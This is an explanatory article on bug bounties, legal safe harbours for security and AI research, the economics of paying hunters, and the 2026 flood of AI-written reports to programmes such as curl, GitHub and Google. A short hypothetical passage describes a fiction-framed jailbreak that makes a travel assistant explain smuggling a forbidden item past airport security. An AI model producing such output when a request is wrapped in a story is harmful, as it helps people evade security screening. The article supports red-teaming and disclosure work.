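# Bug bounties and legal safe harbours for testing algorithms and AI systems

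## How a bug bounty works and why it needs legal cover

A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in a system. The organisation publishes a scope listing the systems, methods and kinds of flaw it will accept, and pays for each report that qualifies. Hundreds of organisations, including Google, the US Department of Defense and Starbucks, buy security flaws from hackers this way, according to *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, a study by Kenway, François and colleagues for the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group on the harms of AI. Some AI developers now also pay people who find ways round the safeguards on their models.

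Looking for flaws in someone else's system can be illegal, even if you mean to help. Many programmes therefore come with a legal safe harbour, which is a promise, prosecution policy or statute that protects good-faith research from legal action. Research counts as good-faith when it aims to find and fix flaws and is designed to avoid harm.

### The life of a report

A hypothetical travel company takes bookings through a website and a phone app, and its bug bounty covers both. The scope excludes the separate firm that handles card payments, because the travel company cannot permit attacks on another firm's computers. The rules also forbid flooding the site with traffic and tricking staff into revealing their passwords.

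A researcher opens two accounts on a booking site and makes a booking on each. The web address of her first booking ends in a number. Still logged in to the first account, she replaces that number with the one from her second booking, and the site shows her the name and passport details for that booking. The server checks that she is logged in, but not that the booking belongs to the account she is using. She stops there. Trying a few thousand more numbers would make a more dramatic demonstration, but it would expose real customers' data. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), bug bounty programmes commonly forbid researchers from opening other people's data on purpose. If a flaw exposes some anyway, the researcher must stop, report it at once and delete every copy.

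Her report gives the two account names, the steps in order, a screenshot and a sentence on what a thief could do with the flaw. The company then triages the report by checking whether the flaw is real, new, in scope and serious. An analyst repeats the steps with two fresh accounts, gets the same result, and searches earlier reports for the flaw. If somebody else had reported it the day before, the researcher would probably earn nothing. Google's bounty for Chromium, the open-source code behind its Chrome browser, was limited to the first report of a problem that the developers did not already know about, under the rules in Chromium Blog's *Encouraging More Chromium Security Research* (2010).

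The analyst rates the flaw as high severity because any customer could exploit it without special tools, and because criminals can use passport numbers. The reward usually depends on severity. At Chromium, a five-person panel set a base reward of $500 and expected to pay $1,337 for a particularly severe or clever bug. The travel company's engineers add the missing check. The researcher repeats her steps and gets an error page, and the company pays her.

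Publication is the last step, and it doesn't always happen. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the affected parties first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time, which Longpre and colleagues say is usually 90 days. Google let people who reported Chromium bugs publish after the bug was fixed and still collect their reward. Chris Evans, who announced that programme, recalled in Duo's *Uprising in the Valley*, an oral history of bounties, that "money wasn't used to buy silence". Kenway and colleagues found, however, that the organisation under test typically holds a right of non-disclosure, so the travel company could well fix the flaw, pay the researcher and keep the matter private.

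### How a bounty differs from other testing

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a published set of rules for how outsiders may test an organisation's systems and report what they find. Every bounty needs such rules, but an organisation can publish them without offering money. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for example, has a policy for accepting reports about its own websites and tells researchers that it pays no rewards.

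In a penetration test, the client pays a firm a set fee to attack its systems for a fixed period, however many flaws the testers find. Alex Rice, who worked on security at Facebook, told Duo that the company budgeted for 52 penetration tests, one a week, and found about 80 vulnerabilities in a year. It then opened a bounty on a Friday and had some 300 confirmed vulnerabilities by Monday morning. Rice was speaking from memory and had by then co-founded a company that sells bounty services. A bounty's first weekend also brings in flaws that people had noticed earlier but had no reason to report. Even allowing for this, the hired firms had missed many vulnerabilities in a year of testing with a very broad brief.

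An auditor checks a system against a fixed standard and reports what passed as well as what failed. A bounty does not give the same assurance, because a month without reports may only mean that nobody looked for flaws.

Red teaming is a method of testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave, and it can take place under any of these arrangements. In computer security, the term referred to a group authorized to imitate an adversary. Longpre and colleagues explain that AI researchers broadened it to cover more kinds of faults, and that the outsiders who do the work may or may not have the developer's explicit consent.

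### Where bounties came from

In their talks on bounties, Evans and his colleagues at Google used to start the history in 1981, with the cheques that the computer scientist Donald Knuth sent to readers who found errors in his books. The first well-documented software bounty was Netscape's "Bugs Bounty", announced on 10 October 1995 for test versions of its Navigator 2.0 browser. *Bugs Bounty??* (1995), a mocking mailing-list post signed "Alice de 'nonymous", reproduces the rules at length. Netscape would pay $1,000 for a security bug that was new, that its staff could reproduce, and that was severe "as defined by Netscape". Lesser security bugs earned a choice of merchandise, and the finders of other severe bugs went into a draw for mugs and polo shirts. The poster mocked the prizes and the fact that Netscape itself decided which bugs in its own software were severe. A Netscape spokeswoman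 told the Associated Press, in The Spokesman-Review's *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*, that the company was the final arbiter of severity.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, already had a long-standing bounty programme when Google copied its $500 base reward for Chromium in January 2010. Google extended the idea to its websites that November, with a top payment of $3,133.70 (Prince, 2010, *Google Expands Vulnerability Program to Web Applications*). Google staff had mostly guessed that they would receive about ten valid reports in the first week, but they received 43. By February 2012 the programme had brought in more than 1,100 genuine issues (Mein, 2012, *Celebrating one year of web vulnerability research*). Google had paid over $410,000 for 730 of them, or roughly $560 each, and about a third earned nothing. Mein also wrote that the vast majority of the early reporters had never filed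 a bug with Google before it offered money, which is better evidence than the totals that payment attracts new people.

Other companies hesitated. Casey Ellis, who ran a security testing business in Australia, asked clients why they did not put up a page and an inbox and invite anyone online to attack their systems. They told him that they did not trust hackers, could not manage conversations with so many people, might not be able to fix everything reported, and did not know how to pay someone in Uzbekistan. Ellis founded Bugcrowd to take on that work, and the company dates the idea to September 2012. HackerOne, its main rival, also dates from 2012. Three of its founders had earlier drawn up a list of 100 technology companies and found a vulnerability in every one, but had little success getting anyone to accept the reports. Such platforms receive and triage reports for their clients and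 handle the payments.

A bounty also changed the researcher's legal position. Dino Dai Zovi, a security researcher of that period, told Duo that someone who reports a vulnerability uninvited is taking a personal risk and has no lawyers. Once a company has published a scope and a price, it has asked for the report, and there is some kind of contract between the two sides.

### Three legal risks

*A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) describes eight areas of US law that can create legal risks for security researchers. Anti-hacking law, the ban on bypassing digital locks, and contract law apply most directly to the kind of testing that bug bounties invite.

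The main federal anti-hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest provision covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation from its owner, or goes beyond the access they have, and so obtains information. The researcher in the travel example had permission to see her first booking from her first account. It is much less clear whether she had permission to reach another booking by editing a web address, and it would be even less clear if that booking had belonged to a stranger. Park and Albert warn that even accessing a server misconfigured to answer commands from anyone has led to CFAA liability.

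Under the CFAA, only a government can bring a criminal case, which may end in prison and a criminal record. A private party can bring a civil case, and the court can order the researcher to pay money or stop the work. A civil claim requires at least $5,000 of harm, but some courts have counted the cost of investigating the intrusion towards that figure. In principle, a company could sue someone who sent it a helpful report by counting the money it spent investigating that report as harm, although some more recent rulings count only technical harm.

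Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, including software. If the travel company encrypts its phone app and the researcher decrypts it to look for mistakes, she may have broken section 1201 even if she infringes no copyright. Most courts reject fair use, the copyright defence that protects much research and criticism, in section 1201 cases. Criminal liability requires a wilful act for commercial advantage or private financial gain. Park and Albert note that this wording could cover a researcher, but prosecutors have generally pursued people who sell bypassing tools. There are exemptions for security research, including a temporary one that comes up for renewal every three years.

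Terms of service are the easiest of these rules to break without noticing. They can bind people who never read them, and anyone who has created an account will find it harder to argue that they aren't bound. Breaking them is a breach of contract, which is a civil matter and leaves no criminal record. An AI developer's usage policy generally forbids inputs that draw out a range of undesirable outputs, and breaching that policy breaches the terms, so a tester can break the contract through ordinary use, such as typing a question.

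Companies often decide that suing a researcher is not worth the expense or the bad publicity. Those with mature security teams also know that threats discourage future reports. Larger organisations without that expertise are more inclined to answer a report with a lawyer's letter. Because the statutes are broad and courts have decided few cases, universities and other employers tend to be cautious even about research that is probably lawful.

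### Four kinds of protection

The simplest protection is a promise from the company. HackerOne's guidance describes a safe harbour as a statement that good-faith researchers have authorisation to test and will not face legal action from the organisation. In the model wording from Longpre and colleagues, the company declares the research authorised under the CFAA, agrees to make no DMCA claim, and waives any terms of service that would prohibit the work. Such a promise does not bind prosecutors or other companies, so the card-payment firm in the travel example could still sue.

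A Department of Justice policy on prosecutions under the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* partly fills that gap. Under the policy, in place since May 2022, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended, good-faith security research. They also should not charge someone with exceeding authorised access solely for breaking the terms of a website open to the public. Defendants cannot enforce the policy in court. It also has no effect on civil suits, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy To Provide Clarity For Cybersecurity Research* points out, and most US states have their own computer crime laws.

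Only a statute can bind both prosecutors and private plaintiffs, and how well it protects researchers depends on its drafting. Section 1201 has long contained permanent exemptions for security testing and encryption research. However, the security-testing exemption requires authorisation from the system's owner, so it does not protect a researcher who lacks it. According to Park and Albert, nobody had successfully used the permanent exemptions as a defence in court.

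None of these measures stops a company from closing an account. That matters little to someone testing a device on their own desk, but most prominent AI models run on the developer's computers, so a researcher who loses the account cannot continue. A technical safe harbour is a developer's promise not to suspend or restrict the accounts of good-faith researchers. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty of telling researchers from attackers, since both may send a model the same requests.

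### Flaws without a clear test

Anyone could repeat the test for the booking flaw, which was whether the first account could open the second account's booking. After the engineers added one check, it no longer could.

Suppose the travel company now adds an AI assistant. A researcher finds a jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model produce output its safeguards are meant to block. When she puts her question in a short story, the assistant explains how to get a forbidden item through airport security. It does so in four attempts out of fifty, and two of the four answers are too vague to use. The analyst must decide whether a success rate of 8 per cent, or perhaps 4 per cent if the vague answers are excluded, is a flaw. If another researcher gets the same advice with a different story, the second report may be a duplicate or a new finding. Severity depends on how much the answer would help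 a smuggler.

The flaw is also harder to repair. The company can retrain the model or add a filter, but the filter may also turn away passengers who only want to know what they can pack, and a third story may still get through. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that patches for machine-learning vulnerabilities often close the hole only partly, and that they cost a lot of money or significantly reduce performance. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to outside testers' findings but contest their severity, set their own timetables for changing safeguards, and do not guarantee that they will act. Netscape's judges had discretion mostly over how serious a bug was, but with the assistant, the company has to judge whether there is a flaw, whether it is new and whether the repair has worked.

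The legal protections also come from security. The Justice Department's policy covers good-faith work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include an assistant giving dangerous advice to a customer with a valid account. In AI testing, "flaw" has a wider meaning and covers any condition or behaviour that breaks a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. HackerOne now offers its clients one safe harbour statement for security research and another for research on AI behaviour, and a company that adopts the first does not automatically agree to the second.

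## The Pentagon's 2016 pilot and the economics of paying for bugs

The US Department of Defense ran the federal government's first bug bounty, a pilot called Hack the Pentagon, from 18 April to 12 May 2016. It paid outsiders to look for flaws in five public websites, including defense.gov. The department published the rules, the results and the cost, so the pilot shows fairly clearly what an organisation gets for its money and what bug hunters get for their time.

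### How the pilot worked

The department hired HackerOne to recruit hunters, triage their reports and pay them. Entrants had to be US persons (broadly, citizens and permanent residents) and could not be on the Treasury's sanctions list, according to DoD News' *“Hack the Pentagon” Cybersecurity Initiative* (2016). Anyone whose report qualified for a bounty then had to pass a basic criminal background check. A hunter could refuse the check but would lose the money. The Washington Times (2016) reported criticism of this rule before the pilot began.

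In return, the department gave entrants legal consent to use specific hacking techniques on the five sites, which supplied the authorisation the CFAA requires. Critical systems were out of scope. The US Digital Service (USDS) told Congress in *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites* that a team stood by to fix flaws as reports came in. The organisers also held daily calls and agreed in advance how to respond if a hunter strayed out of scope. Using HackerOne helped reassure hunters who feared the Pentagon wanted their details for a database of hackers.

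The first report arrived 13 minutes after the bounty opened. By the end, 1,410 people had registered and the department had received 1,189 reports, according to the Department of Defense's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016). Of those reports, 138 (12 per cent) described a valid flaw that nobody had already reported. Federal News Network noted that many of the others were duplicates. FCW (2016), a magazine on government technology, counted 252 people who sent at least one report and 117 who earned money. They each earned between $100 and about $15,000, and the top figure covered several bugs, according to Gizmodo's *Hackers Hacked the Pentagon and Found Quite a Few Bugs*.

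### The million-dollar comparison

The pilot cost $150,000, about half of which went to the hunters. The total comes to just under $1,100 for each valid flaw. The bounties alone averaged about $540 per flaw, close to what Google paid per rewarded issue in the early years of its web programme.

The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit. Neither the fact sheet nor the report to Congress explains how it reached that figure. USDS describes the $150,000 as the contract cost, so it probably excludes the wages of the government staff who ran the pilot and repaired the sites. That work can be considerable. For *The platformization of cybersecurity*, Plantin and Hurel interviewed 13 managers of bounty programmes about the coordination that platforms leave to their clients. A bounty also doesn't give the assurance of an audit, because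 the 1,410 hunters may all have tested the same parts of the sites.

The better evidence for the pilot is the 138 flaws its hunters found that the department's earlier penetration tests had missed. A second bounty at the end of 2016, Hack the Army, had 371 registered hunters and turned up another 118 unknown flaws in three weeks, according to USDS's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017). The department also began writing a vulnerability disclosure policy so that people could report flaws without fear of prosecution when no bounty was running.

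### Choosing the terms

The pilot was open to anyone who met the entry rules. Many companies instead run private programmes, inviting a small group of hunters, at least at first. Sridhar and Ng (2021) report in *Hacking for good* that public programmes on HackerOne engage 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones on average, but receive about ten times as many invalid reports, all of which someone has to read. At the last count they cite, 79 per cent of programmes were private.

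A time limit lets an organisation pay for only the weeks when reports arrive fastest and have its engineers ready for them. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, followed 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that the rate of discovery typically fell in inverse proportion to time raised to the power 0.4. At that rate, the tenth week brings about 40 per cent as many bugs as the first, and the last week of the year about 20 per cent. Researchers therefore keep finding bugs for a long time, and engineers add new ones as they change the code. A short bounty misses these later bugs. The Pentagon announced plans for a continuing programme within weeks of finishing its pilot.

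Prices can be flat or tiered. A flat price is simple, but it encourages hunters to look for the easiest bugs. The Pentagon paid according to severity, and Google also considers where the flaw is. Until July 2024, Google's main programme offered up to $31,337 for a flaw that let an attacker run code on Google's servers and as little as $100 for a lesser flaw in a low-priority product, according to the price table in Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*.

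Even the top bounties rarely match the prices paid by exploit brokers, who buy flaws and may resell them to people who want to use them. Wang and colleagues report that brokers offer orders of magnitude more than bounty programmes, although brokers want only a few kinds of bug. HackerOne modelled this trade with researchers from MIT and Harvard, and reported in *The Wolves of Vuln Street* that price alone does not control the market and that paying for better bug-finding tools is a more efficient way to shrink attackers' stock of unknown flaws.

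Most programmes pay only the first person to report a bug, which stops hunters from sharing a find with friends so that each can claim the reward. The rule also rewards speed, but it leaves later finders unpaid for their work. The longer a company takes to fix a bug, the more people can find it and earn nothing. Maillart and colleagues describe an alternative from the researcher Ozment, in which the reward starts low and rises steadily until somebody reports a bug. A hunter who has found one must weigh the larger reward for waiting against the risk that a rival will report it first. The company must choose a starting price and a rate of increase without knowing how hard its bugs are to find.

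### What a hunter can expect to earn

A hunter's expected return is the chance of finding a valid bug, times the chance of being first to report it, times the bounty, less the cost of the time spent looking:

expected return = (p × q × B) − (h × w)

Here p is the chance of finding a bug, q the chance of being first, B the bounty, h the hours of work and w what an hour is worth to the hunter. The numbers below are invented.

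| Hunter | p | q | B | h × w | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer, in her spare time | 0.3 | 0.6 | $1,000 | 20 × $25 | −$320 |
| The same developer, at double the bounty | 0.3 | 0.6 | $2,000 | 20 × $25 | −$140 |
| Student with few other ways to earn | 0.3 | 0.6 | $1,000 | 20 × $5 | +$80 |
| Experienced hunter in a newly opened programme | 0.7 | 0.8 | $1,000 | 10 × $40 | +$160 |

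The developer would need a bounty of about $2,800 to break even, so doubling the bounty is not enough to attract her. The student comes out ahead on average, but he has only an 18 per cent chance of being paid for any one search. If he spends 100 hours on five such searches, he has a 37 per cent chance of earning nothing.

Actual earnings are very uneven too. In the Pentagon pilot, the top earner took about a fifth of the bounty money, and the other 116 earners averaged a little over $500. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) found in payment data from HackerOne and Facebook that the 7 per cent of participants with ten or more bugs had collected 39 per cent of the bounties.

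### Why programmes need new hunters

Maillart and colleagues found that a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many bugs. Individual hunters, however, soon struggled to find more bugs in any one programme. The researchers calculated a hunter's expected payoff by multiplying the chance of reaching a given number of bugs by the total reward for that many. Within a single programme, the expected payoff at ten bugs was only about a third of what it was at one. Across all the programmes together, it rose slowly with the number of bugs, so a hunter did better by switching programmes than by continuing to search the same one.

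Their explanation is that each person has a particular mix of skills and habits of mind, finds the bugs that this mix exposes, and then has little left to find. They advise programmes to focus on recruiting new people rather than keeping those who have already done well, and to advertise major software updates so that hunters return to test the new code. They also criticise Uber for using its bounty to find hunters to hire, since people who don't expect a job offer may lose interest.

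The data cannot show what would happen if a particular company doubled its number of hunters, because large and popular software probably attracts more hunters and also contains more bugs. Some hunters may also have left a programme because they were bored, while many bugs remained. But the advice fits the Pentagon's experience, where a new group of hunters found bugs that earlier testers had missed.

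If hunters move on so readily, new programmes might draw them away from existing ones. Maillart and colleagues estimated that each additional programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect in a larger dataset that included private programmes, whose invited hunters may be less likely to switch. They did find that older programmes received fewer valid reports. A programme at the 75th percentile of age received about 2.6 fewer a month than one at the 25th, a large difference given that the median programme received four.

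### Whether higher bounties bring more bugs

Sridhar, an academic, and Ng, a data scientist at HackerOne, analysed more than 3,800 monthly observations of HackerOne programmes between August 2014 and January 2020. They estimated the price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in valid reports for each 1 per cent change in the bounty. At the median, it was between 0.1 and 0.2. Raising bounties by 10 per cent would therefore bring only 1 or 2 per cent more valid reports, and a typical programme that doubled its bounties would gain less than one report a month.

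They acknowledge that the true figure is probably higher, because they could not control for severity. A programme whose easy bugs have already been found may pay more for each hard one that remains, which makes high prices look less effective than they are. The study used statistical techniques to separate cause from effect for new programmes and for the speed of repairs, but not for the bounty. HackerOne's programme managers suspected that the average hid a difference between beginners, who wanted experience and would work for almost any price, and top hunters, who chose the programmes that paid well.

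Google's experience supports them. In July 2024 the company raised its maximum reward for bugs in its most sensitive systems, which it calls Tier 0, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The elasticity was 0.21 across all bugs, close to the HackerOne estimate, and 7.24 for Tier 0 bugs. The Tier 0 figure rests on only about six bugs before the change and 20 after it, and its plausible range runs from 2.2, which is still about ten times the overall figure, to 32.

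The number of newcomers per month hardly changed, but the higher rewards attracted a small group of unusually productive new hunters, and established hunters found more Tier 0 bugs than before. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants find bugs by chance during other work and will report them for any reasonable sum, while a minority hunt for a living and respond to higher rewards.

Some of the results are weaker. Bugs that reviewers rated as high or critical in severity had an elasticity of only 0.26, so the large response depended on where Google raised rewards, not on severity in general. Google also opened a separate bounty for its cloud products that October. When the researchers excluded cloud bugs, the overall increase disappeared, although the rise in Tier 0 bugs remained. They had no data on how many bugs existed, and AI bug-hunting tools have been released since the period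 they studied. Still, a company that wants more reports of its worst bugs would do better to raise the top rewards than to raise them all.

### What hunters say they want

For *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues had 56 hunters list what mattered to them, asked 159 to rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. From the ratings, they estimated that hunters would put money, the top benefit, above learning only 53 per cent of the time and above reputation 80 per cent of the time.

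Money is hunters' main motive, which is consistent with a low elasticity because someone may refuse to work for nothing and still not work harder for an extra 10 per cent. When hunters choose between programmes, scope matters more than rewards because a wider scope gives them more places to look. In terms of the formula, they care about p at least as much as B. Their worst problems were slow or missing replies and rewards lower than they expected, and a company can fix both without paying more.

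Only four of the 56 hunters mentioned a legal safe harbour unprompted as a benefit of bounties. When the larger group saw it on a list, they rated it fourth out of ten, ahead of flexible hours and career prospects. They rated fear of legal threats near the bottom of the list of challenges, perhaps because people who work inside bounty programmes already have some protection. The survey would also have missed anyone who stayed away because of the legal risk.

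### Hunters as gig workers

Ellis and Stevens criticise the bounty model in *Bounty Everything* (2022), a report for the research institute Data & Society. Drawing on interviews with hackers, they describe bounty hunting as gig work that leaves the risk with the worker, because companies pay for accepted bugs but not for the time spent searching. Akgul and colleagues credit them with identifying several of the problems that hunters later listed in the survey, including duplicates, downgraded rewards, irregular income, burnout and non-disclosure agreements that stop hunters from publishing. In *Report Launch*, a post announcing the report, Stevens described an industry that "encloses flaws".

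The Pentagon's figures give an idea of how much searching goes unpaid. The bounties came to about $53 per registered participant. If participants had spent an average of five hours each searching for bugs, they would have earned an average of about $11 an hour, and more than nine in ten would have earned nothing. This is only a rough guide, because some surely registered and never looked.

Ellis and Stevens also argue that a badly designed bounty lets companies rush out unfinished products and rely on "a global pool of insecure workers" to find the faults cheaply afterwards.

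The platforms reply that bounties open security work to people it used to shut out. Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It*, reporting on a HackerOne survey of nearly 1,700 hunters, pointed out that bounty hunting does not necessarily require the business skills, particular education or right location that security consulting often demands. Most hunters work part time, according to Sridhar and Ng, and 27 per cent are full-time students who like the flexibility. David Dworken, an 18-year-old who reported several flaws during the Pentagon pilot, told DoD News that he enjoyed the money and the chance to do some good.

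Hunters in the survey by Akgul and colleagues were likewise more likely to name flexibility as a benefit than stress and uncertainty as a problem. Just over half of those who rated the factors worked ten hours a week or less. Of those who reported their bounty income, almost four in five earned under $30,000 a year. A student with a free weekend loses little from an unpaid search and may learn something. An unpaid search is much more serious for someone who has to pay the rent with bounties, and these surveys don't include the people who gave up because they couldn't earn enough to do so.

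Sridhar and Ng call the low elasticity good news for small companies, which can attract hunters without paying much. But if most hunters will accept low pay in exchange for experience, companies have little reason to offer them more.

Seven of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed thought pay should reflect effort as well as results. Google partly does this by paying established hunters a retainer, with bonuses for what they find. Jack Cable, a leading hunter on HackerOne, told Sridhar and Ng that he found the model attractive. A retainer pays hunters even when they find nothing, but companies offer it to people with a record of finding bugs, so beginners still have to build that record unpaid.

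## Programmes swamped by AI-written reports

Somebody has to read every bounty report, and the effort of writing one used to limit how many arrived. A language model can now write a convincing false report in minutes. Suppose each costs the sender $1 in computing and has a 1 per cent chance of earning $250. The sender makes an average of $1.50 per report and so has an incentive to send thousands, while the organisation may spend $200 checking each one. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* likewise argues that convincing text has become cheap to produce but not to check. In three weeks of March 2026, Bugcrowd's triage queue grew by 334 per cent, almost entirely because of low-quality reports.

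### The cost of a valid report

The triage cost per valid report is the cost of checking one report divided by the share of reports that are valid. If checking a report costs $200 and 20 per cent of reports are valid, an organisation spends $1,000 on triage for each real flaw. If the share falls to 5 per cent, it spends $4,000, before paying any bounty or fixing the flaw. The dollar figures are illustrative, but 20 per cent is a realistic starting point. The security company Sophos has paid for 1,343 of the 7,091 reports it has received since December 2017, or 19 per cent, according to its *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*.

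AI can also flood a programme with true reports, which cause a different problem. The table compares the two, assuming each repair takes 20 hours.

| | Reports a month | Valid share | Valid reports | Triage cost | Triage cost per valid report | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 20% | 4 | $4,000 | $1,000 | 80 hours |
| Flood of false reports | 80 | 5% | 4 | $16,000 | $4,000 | 80 hours |
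| Flood of true reports | 80 | 20% | 16 | $16,000 | $1,000 | 320 hours |

False reports make the organisation spend four times as much to learn about the same four flaws. True reports don't increase what it spends to confirm each flaw, but fixing the flaws now takes two full-time engineers.

*AI bug bounty in 2026*, a post on a site for software developers, says reports to HackerOne rose 76 per cent in the year to March 2026, while the valid share stayed at 25 per cent. It concludes that almost all of the increase was noise. But if those figures are right, the number of valid reports also rose by 76 per cent, and a quarter of the additional reports were valid.

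### From false reports to true ones at curl

The curl project makes free software for transferring data, which runs in phones, cars and games consoles. By May 2025 its founder, Daniel Stenberg, had lost patience with AI-written reports. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), he said that curl had not seen a single valid report made with AI's help and that he would charge the senders if he could. The project began asking reporters whether they had used AI, and banned those who sent junk. According to LWN, a news site on free software, people stopped admitting that they used AI after three or four reports, and anyone banned could open a new account the next day.

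Curl stopped paying for bugs on 1 February 2026 because it was receiving so many junk reports. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, where it received only eight reports that month, one of them real, as Stenberg (2026) noted in *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026*. The team soon decided the move had been a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without paying for bugs, according to Stenberg (2026) in *curl security moves again*.

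The reports then became more numerous and much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. Some 15 to 16 per cent described a real vulnerability, at least as high a share as in 2024, before the AI reports arrived. In May the project was receiving more than one report a day. For each one, Stenberg had to verify the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, and draft a public advisory. He wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) that he was spending almost all his days on this and worried about his teammates. Halfway through the release cycle, the team had already confirmed a record 12 vulnerabilities.

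Ending the bounty may have driven away some of the people sending junk. However, maintainers of 27 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend, so better AI models probably explain much of the improvement. Reports kept arriving in large numbers after the bounty ended.

The curl project closed to vulnerability reports for all of July so that its maintainers could rest. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, hoping that outsiders will help with the work. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts from the autumn, Stenberg accepts that public reporting gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws. He also writes that invented reports have practically disappeared, although all of the hundreds of recent reports involved AI.

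The share of reports counted as valid depends on how a project defines a vulnerability. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted five, or 11 per cent, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs, so 41 of the findings identified something worth fixing. Three others were not bugs at all, and one report was so wrong that its proposed patch would have created the flaw it described. Curl had also raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, which reduces the valid share even if the reports stay the same.

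### GitHub and Google restrict their bounties

GitHub, which hosts software projects, first tightened its rules in May 2026. It began requiring a working demonstration of each flaw and rewarding minor finds with merchandise instead of money. In *Raising the bar*, GitHub welcomes AI tools as long as the researcher checks the results.

In July GitHub went further and split its bounty programme in two. Anyone can still report through the public programme, but the highest rewards go to an invited group. The table compares the new rewards, from GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026), with the old ranges, from TechRadar's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

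| Severity | Old range | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $500–$1,000 | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000–$5,000 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000–$20,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000–$30,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) gives $20,000 as the bottom of the old critical range. By either figure, invited researchers mostly get the old top payout, and everyone else gets the old minimum or less.

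A researcher earns an invitation by reporting one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. Someone who qualifies with four medium findings receives $8,000 for them, while an invited researcher would have received $30,000.

GitHub's stated reason was a growing queue of reports. It mainly blamed noise, including "low-effort and AI-generated reports", but said that researchers it already worked with had also sped up. It did not publish the number of reports or the share that were valid, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the queue was junk. Cutting payouts alone probably won't deter people who send junk, since a report that costs $1 to produce and has a 1 per cent chance of earning $250 is still profitable on average. GitHub also set a minimum Signal, a HackerOne score based on how a researcher's past reports turned out, and that is more likely to work.

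Google's open-source bounty covers software that the company releases for anyone to use, such as the programming language Go. It paid between $100 and $31,337 per flaw, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). In March 2026, CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026) reported that Google would no longer accept AI-generated submissions. In the narrower statement that the article quoted, Google complained of invented details and trivial bugs, and asked for stronger proof, such as a reproduction in its automated testing system.

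That was not enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in these products. It cited "a significant rise in automated submissions" and said that the vast majority were invalid, but gave no figures. Google still accepts reports about the systems that build and distribute the software (the supply chain), and plans an update on the programme in the first quarter of 2027. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, notes that Google now directs researchers to its other bounties and to a scheme that pays for security improvements to its open-source code.

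Google had spent much of the year promoting AI as a way to find bugs, notes Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. The company still supports bounties in general. It paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expects to pay more in 2026, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*.

HackerOne gave the opposite reason for pausing the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that paid for reports of flaws in open-source software. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reported that HackerOne said the balance between findings and the capacity to fix them had shifted. Node.js, a widely used system for running web applications, lost its bounty funding and stopped paying for reports, although it still accepts them.

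### Whom the filters keep out

Node.js had already tried a reputation threshold. After receiving over 30 reports between mid-December and mid-January, more than its team could handle, it began to require a Signal (HackerOne's reputation score) of at least 1.0. Since 19 February, newcomers without a score have had to contact the team through a chat group instead of using the HackerOne form, according to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). GitHub, by contrast, allows newcomers up to four reports to establish a record.

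Such thresholds exclude newcomers, whom bounties most need because established hunters soon run out of bugs to find in any one programme. Stenberg says that most of curl's reports come from people who have never reported to the project before. A spammer can also get four free attempts with each new account. Bugcrowd has responded with mandatory identity checks, limits on how fast people can submit reports, and tests to block bots. Identity checks make bans harder to evade, but they may drive away researchers who use a pseudonym because they fear legal trouble.

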